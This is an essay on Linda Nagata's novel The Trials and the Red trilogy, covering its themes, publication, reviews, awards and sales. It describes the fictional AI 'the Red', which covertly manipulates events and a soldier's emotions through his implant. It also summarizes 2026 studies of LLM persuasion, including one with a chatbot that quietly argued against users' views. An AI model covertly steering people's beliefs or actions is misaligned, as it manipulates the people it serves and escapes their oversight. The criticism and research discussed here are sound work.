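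Once people know that the Red arranges events, they stop believing in accidents. The research station where Shelley steals the helicopter turns out to belong to Jaynie, who thought he was dead. He is sure that this is no coincidence and wonders whether the Red sent him there to talk her out of her plans. But there is also an ordinary explanation, since the station is one of the few shelters within reach of the platform, the two sites have an agreement to help each other in emergencies, and Glover was already heading there. Shelley could still be right, but he has no way to check.

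### Destroy it, escape it, obey it or control it

Sheridan tried to destroy the Red. In the vignette, the vice president is tempted to try again because no government would retaliate on the Red's behalf. The national security adviser answers that nobody can remove it without tearing down the Cloud "and our civilization with it".

Jaynie wants to escape. She has given up her skullcap and bought a place in a private expedition to Mars, using the fortune that Shelley helped her and Delphi get in *The Trials*. Like the Shell Cities in "Nightside on Callisto", she is counting on distance for safety, and Nagata gave the old soldier in that story the same name and nickname as Jaynie. Her plan is reasonable if the Red depends on fast connections. But on Callisto the hostile code arrived as cargo. Many of the people paying for the Mars expedition are also dragons, so Jaynie would be leaving the Red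 behind with members of the class that set off Coma Day. Shelley tells her that going to Mars is suicide. She offers to have the wiring taken out of his head and bring him along, and he refuses.

Shelley obeys the Red but tells his recruits never to trust it. Nicoll observes that this works only as long as Shelley can convince himself that his deplorable actions serve the greater good, and that he and the Red increasingly disagree about what that is. The raid on Deep Winter Sigil shows that distrusting the Red makes him a more careful soldier once he is on the ice but doesn't help him decide whether to go. He could not have known that the laboratory was harmless until he had attacked it, and he blames his squad's arrival for the massacre there.

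The Chairman proposes to treat the Red as the United States treats China or Russia. The country should accept that the Red exists, anticipate its goals, help it when its actions are favourable and try to block it when they aren't. The ethicist also wants to study it and learn from it. This sounds like the most sensible advice anyone gives in the story, and people could follow it without settling whether the Red is conscious. But they would need some ability to predict what the Red will do, which the people at the meeting have just failed to show.

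The Chairman also argues that whoever masters the Red first will have a silent way into most of the world's systems, so he wants the government to make controlling or countering it the highest priority. He is thinking about defence, but his argument would appeal just as much to a dragon or a rival state, and each would have to hurry to beat the others. In *Going Dark*, people do try to seize the Red, which makes Shelley's habit of obedience more dangerous, because a soldier who acts on feelings he cannot question would act for whoever had learned to send them.

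### The Red and real AI

Nagata deliberately made the Red unlike the usual AI of science fiction. In an interview quoted in her blog post *SF Signal Interview & Storybundle* (2015), she describes the genre's standard plot, in which a complex program becomes self-aware, starts acting like a human and turns into a nuisance. She thought this "isn't a very useful transformation, from a practical perspective." The same year, she told Liptak that conscious AI looked as far away as ever, but that people were already meeting systems that were clever without being conscious. She wanted to ask what would happen if that continued. She also said that science fiction writers are tempted to push events past plausibility into something essentially spiritual, and that she had tried to keep *Going Dark* grounded in a soldier's experience of war.

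Neither Nagata nor her reviewers compare the Red with the AI of 2026, but one difference is that nobody knows who made the Red, while well-known companies make today's leading models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Hidden influence seems to be much weaker than open argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a trial with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This result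 counts against the plausibility of "Nightside on Callisto", where the Red uses a tide of information to guide billions of people on Earth. It counts less against the novels, because the chatbot had only words, while the Red can reach directly into Shelley's brain.

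## How was The Trials published and received?

Nagata meant to publish *The Trials* herself. In 2013 she had brought out *The Red: First Light* through her own company, Mythic Island Press, without offering it to a traditional publisher. She admitted to Liptak that she had a chip on her shoulder about them. She hired the novelist Judith Tarr as an editor. In a Reddit Q&A shortly before *Going Dark* came out, Nagata recalled that Tarr returned the manuscript with more than 700 comments. Nagata was devastated and at times furious, but she acted on most of them and added about ten thousand words.

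Nagata scheduled the sequel, then called *The Red: Trials*, for May 2014. That February the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America (SFWA) shortlisted the first novel for its Nebula Award, and Nagata resumed talking with her long-time agent, who had had little to do since she began publishing her own books. He read *The Red: First Light*, loved it, and asked to auction it with the sequel and an unwritten third novel. Nagata wrote in *An Offer I Couldn't Refuse* (2014) that she added up what the book had earned, estimated what it might still earn, and agreed on condition that she could walk away. She still planned to release the sequel on time, but during the auction she agreed to a request to hold it back, although she lost what she called a wonderful publicity opportunity, presumably the attention from the Nebula shortlist.

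Joe Monti, executive editor at Simon & Schuster's new imprint Saga Press, bought all three books. Nagata announced the sale in September 2014 and took the first novel off the market. Saga reissued it on 30 June 2015 with minor changes. *The Trials* followed on 18 August, according to Browning, and *Going Dark* on 3 November.

Saga also released each novel in hardcover, mass-market paperback and ebook at the same time. Publishers usually start with a hardcover and an expensive ebook, then bring out the paperback a year later. In *One Year Anniversary*, Nagata (2016) said the plan had thrilled her because libraries and collectors could buy the hardcover while ordinary readers got a reasonable price. But without a later paperback release, she got no second round of publicity.

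Nagata kept the right to publish *The Trials* in the United Kingdom and Australia, which is why some catalogues list a Mythic Island Press ebook. FictionDB dates that ebook to August 2015, the same month as Saga's editions, so the listing doesn't mean that she self-published the novel before Saga bought it. She had self-published *The Red: First Light*, which reached the Nebula shortlist and then attracted a big publisher.

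### The opening and the structure

Reviewers disagreed most about the court-martial. Open Letters Monthly's reviewer found the courtroom scenes the most gripping part of the book, slightly ahead of its long climax, and predicted that the trilogy would be a minor classic if the third volume held up. Stefan Raets, who reviewed the novel for the site now called Reactor, had been looking forward to it but found the first hundred pages or so a let-down. He compared the legal detail to John Grisham's, which he didn't consider a fault in itself, and credited Nagata with keeping the story moving. He was more bothered by the recap of the first novel, which he found clumsy because Shelley has to narrate events he already knows. Raets allowed that readers might need the help after two years.

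Only readers of the self-published edition had waited that long. Readers who discovered the series through Saga could start *The Trials* seven weeks after Saga's edition of the first book came out. Nagata wrote the opening during the Manning trial, well before Saga set its schedule, so the recap may be left over from her original plan.

Liptak had asked Nagata how she kept readers interested through a courtroom drama. She told him that courtroom stories are inherently interesting, that this one includes security problems and political manoeuvring, and that the trial is only the beginning. Raets eventually took a similar view. He thought the book's strong finish would make readers forget its slow start.

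Liptak, reviewing the trilogy for Lightspeed, called *The Trials* a weird book that ought almost to be three novels: the trial and its aftermath, the hunt for the warheads, and the mission into orbit. He thought Nagata had designed the parts like episodes of a television series, which seems right, given that she had already divided the first novel into episodes of *Linked Combat Squad*. He called the result scattered but not disorganised. *'The Trials' by Linda Nagata* (2019), a post on a reader's blog, is more critical. The blogger complains that the novel alternates between a slow walk and a sprint, that some fights seem to be there to break up a boring stretch, and that the soldiers never have time to develop chemistry. Raets also found some newer squad members less compelling than the ones who died in the first book.

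Browning had nearly the opposite impression and thought the action was more closely contained than before. But she was looking at Shelley and what the Red has done to his life, while Liptak was looking at the missions. The plot can jump from a courthouse to a space station and still stay close to Shelley. Browning considered *The Trials* a middle volume that takes readers deeper into the characters while preparing for a big ending.

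### Shelley, the women soldiers and the politics

The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer called *The Trials* a superior thriller because of its flawed but sympathetic hero, believable and highly competent women soldiers, and heart-pounding action. The reviewer advised newcomers to begin with the first book.

Liptak especially admired the chapters after the pardon, when Shelley goes home to New York. He wrote in Lightspeed that he had seldom seen anyone really address wartime trauma, and that Nagata did it well. The blogger at siderite.dev thought the constant brain stimulation completely disconnected Shelley's feelings and motives from the reader's. Nagata risks this reaction because most war novels use a breakdown to show how badly a soldier is hurt, and the skullnet calms Shelley before a breakdown can get very far. She has to show the damage in the seconds before the device takes effect, as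 when his hands shake over the tablet. This was enough for Browning, who wrote that Shelley had stopped being a character and become real.

Nagata criticized her women characters more than Publishers Weekly did. During the Reddit session, a reader said that most of her protagonists seemed to be men and asked whether she had considered a largely female cast. Nagata replied that she had once counted and found the split about even. But while working on short stories, she had recently noticed that she became "more formalized" when writing women, and she said she needed to work on it. Her next military novel, *The Last Good Man* (2017), has an older woman as its protagonist.

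The politics of *The Trials* are overt. Publishers Weekly's reviewer called it a perfect conspiracy fantasy that condemns the US government and the richest one per cent equally. Liptak read the trilogy as arguing that a few people pursuing wealth and power can drive the world to destruction, and that saving it would require a revolution in who holds power. He noted that Nagata stops short of such a revolution because Shelley only ever deals with the next crisis. This is true of *The Trials*, where the pardon leads straight into another hunt for bombs. Reviewing *Going Dark*, Nicoll was uneasy that the trilogy's main defence against scheming oligarchs is inhuman intellects whose urges nobody understands.

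Raets most liked the book's picture of the country after Coma Day, which reminded him of Will McIntosh's *Soft Apocalypse*, a novel in which society collapses slowly. But he didn't believe in Shelley's lie-detection software. If it were as reliable as it seems, he argued, it would have changed society far more than Nagata shows. That is a fair objection to any story with such a device, especially one that begins with a trial.

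### The complaints about the ending

The harshest criticism concerns the Red and the trilogy's ending, so most of it is about *Going Dark*. The siderite.dev blogger, who likened Shelley's obedience to Stockholm syndrome, had loved the first novel but was disappointed by the sequels. The blogger found no real closure on any of the important questions and suspected that publishers had forced Nagata to write a trilogy. That suspicion is mostly wrong, because Nagata had scheduled the second book before Saga was involved, and she told Liptak that she was already debating whether to write one sequel or two when the first novel was nearly finished. The Saga contract did, however, commit her to a third book that she had not yet started.

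*'Going Dark' by Linda Nagata* (2019), from the same reader's blog as the post on *The Trials*, makes a similar complaint. The blogger enjoyed the non-stop action but thought it left little room for character, and that the book ended suddenly without answering the questions it raises about AI and politics. Liptak wrote in Lightspeed that the trilogy doesn't explain what the Red ultimately wants, why it chose Shelley, or how the story ends. He thought these gaps kept an excellent work from being great. Publishers Weekly's reviewer, however, expected readers who had loved the first two books to find *Going Dark* a fitting conclusion.

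Nagata's wish to keep *Going Dark* grounded in a soldier's experience partly answers this. A soldier in Shelley's position would probably never learn what the Red wants, and a scene in which it explained itself could easily have become the spiritual turn she was trying to avoid. But Shelley could plausibly have found out why the Red picked him, and realism doesn't require his story to stop abruptly. Nagata told Liptak that the book was the hardest of the three to write. She had to end the story meaningfully without repeating herself, and she kept re-plotting it as she went, but she was satisfied with the result. Readers who knew her earlier novels may have been less surprised, since the SF Encyclopedia remarks that none of her tales seems to come to a permanent halt.

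### What critics compared it to

Critics most often compare Nagata with Joe Haldeman, a Vietnam veteran whose novel *The Forever War* follows soldiers through a long and pointless war in space. The SF Encyclopedia places the trilogy in the line of military science fiction that he pioneered, and Barnes & Noble's reviewer described the technology as Tom Clancy meets Joe Haldeman. Nicoll compared the first novel favourably with *The Forever War* and with Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers*, an older and more enthusiastic book about infantry in powered suits. He thought Nagata had considered her equipment more carefully than Haldeman or Heinlein had. Her exoskeletons make soldiers stronger and faster but leave them vulnerable. He also found *The Red: First Light* much more interesting than Haldeman's later *Forever Peace*, whose soldiers are linked brain to brain.

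None of these books has anything like the Red, so critics compared it to other works. Nicoll was reminded of "Something Up There Likes Me", Alfred Bester's story about an intelligent satellite that meddles in human affairs, as Haldeman might have written it. He conceded that the comparison would help only older readers. For *Going Dark*, he added Charlie's Angels, who also never see their employer. Liptak thought of *Person of Interest*, a television series about a surveillance AI that one character calls a god. When he raised it with Nagata, she talked about how long AI has been popular in science fiction and didn't mention the show.

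Most of these comparisons are with the first novel. Writing about *The Trials* itself, Liptak compared Shelley to Jim Holden, the hero of James S. A. Corey's *Expanse* novels, because both are optimists whose simple idea of good and evil helps them see past the distractions around them.

### Awards

The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Linda Nagata Chronology* lists honours for the first and third novels but has no entry for *The Trials*, and Nagata lists no honours for it on her own website. The first novel, *The Red: First Light*, was a Nebula nominee and a finalist for the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, which a jury gives to the best science fiction novel of the year. It also came tenth among science fiction novels in the Locus Awards. The third, *Going Dark*, tied for second place in the 2016 Campbell with Adam Roberts's *The Thing Itself*, behind Eleanor Lerman's *Radiomen*, as Locus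 reported in *2016 Campbell and Sturgeon Awards Winners* (2016).

The first novel is often described as the first self-published book to make the Nebula shortlist for best novel. When the nomination was announced, Nagata (2014) said in *2013 Nebula Nominee* that she hadn't done the research and was going by the consensus on Twitter. She and Liptak have both since stated the claim as fact.

*The Trials* and *Going Dark* came out in the same year, so both were eligible for the same prizes. Before Hugo nominations closed in March 2016, Nagata (2016) asked readers to consider *Going Dark*, adding that *The Trials* was eligible too, "if you're truly enthusiastic". Her choice to favor one book was understandable, though *The Trials* had poor chances anyway as a middle volume that depends on its predecessor.

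### Sales and afterlife

When Nagata signed with Saga, she hoped to earn a reasonable income from writing for essentially the first time in her life. She, her agent and her editor all expected *The Red: First Light* to be her breakout novel. Nagata (2025) reported in *The breakout novel that wasn't* that reviews were mostly good but sales "never amounted to much". She stopped promoting the trilogy once it was obvious that royalties would never cover her advance, so the publisher would pay her nothing more.

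Nagata doesn't say why the books sold poorly. The first novel was off the market for more than nine months after its award nominations, and all three books shared a single burst of publicity in 2015, but neither fact is strong evidence of the cause. Some film-makers were interested, though Nagata said in 2015 that nothing was close to development.

Ebooks made it harder for Nagata to recover the rights, because a publisher can keep a digital edition on sale without paying to store it. Saga refused her first request, two or three years before the 2025 newsletter, but agreed when she asked again in early 2025. Mythic Island Press now sells the ebooks of all three novels worldwide. In February 2025 she had two drawers of Saga author copies, which she offered to sign for buyers in the United States.

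The clearest claim for the trilogy's influence came in 2020, when the entertainment site Polygon included it among fifteen recent books that "forever shaped the genre". The entry names the trilogy but discusses only the first novel, according to Science Fiction Awards Database's *Andrew Liptak, 15 recent sci-fi books that forever shaped the genre*. Liptak, who compiled the list, had also interviewed Nagata, reviewed all three novels, and published a related story of hers in an anthology he co-edited, *War Stories*, as he disclosed in his Lightspeed column. His enthusiasm is evidently sincere, but it accounts for a good part of the attention the trilogy has had. Nagata (2020) called the list one man's opinion and thanked him for it.

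The US Air Force Academy chose one of Nagata's books for its class of 2026's shared reading programme, but it was a collection, *Attitude and Other Stories*. Web searches found no scholarly studies of the trilogy and no discussion of it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, though they didn't cover academic databases.
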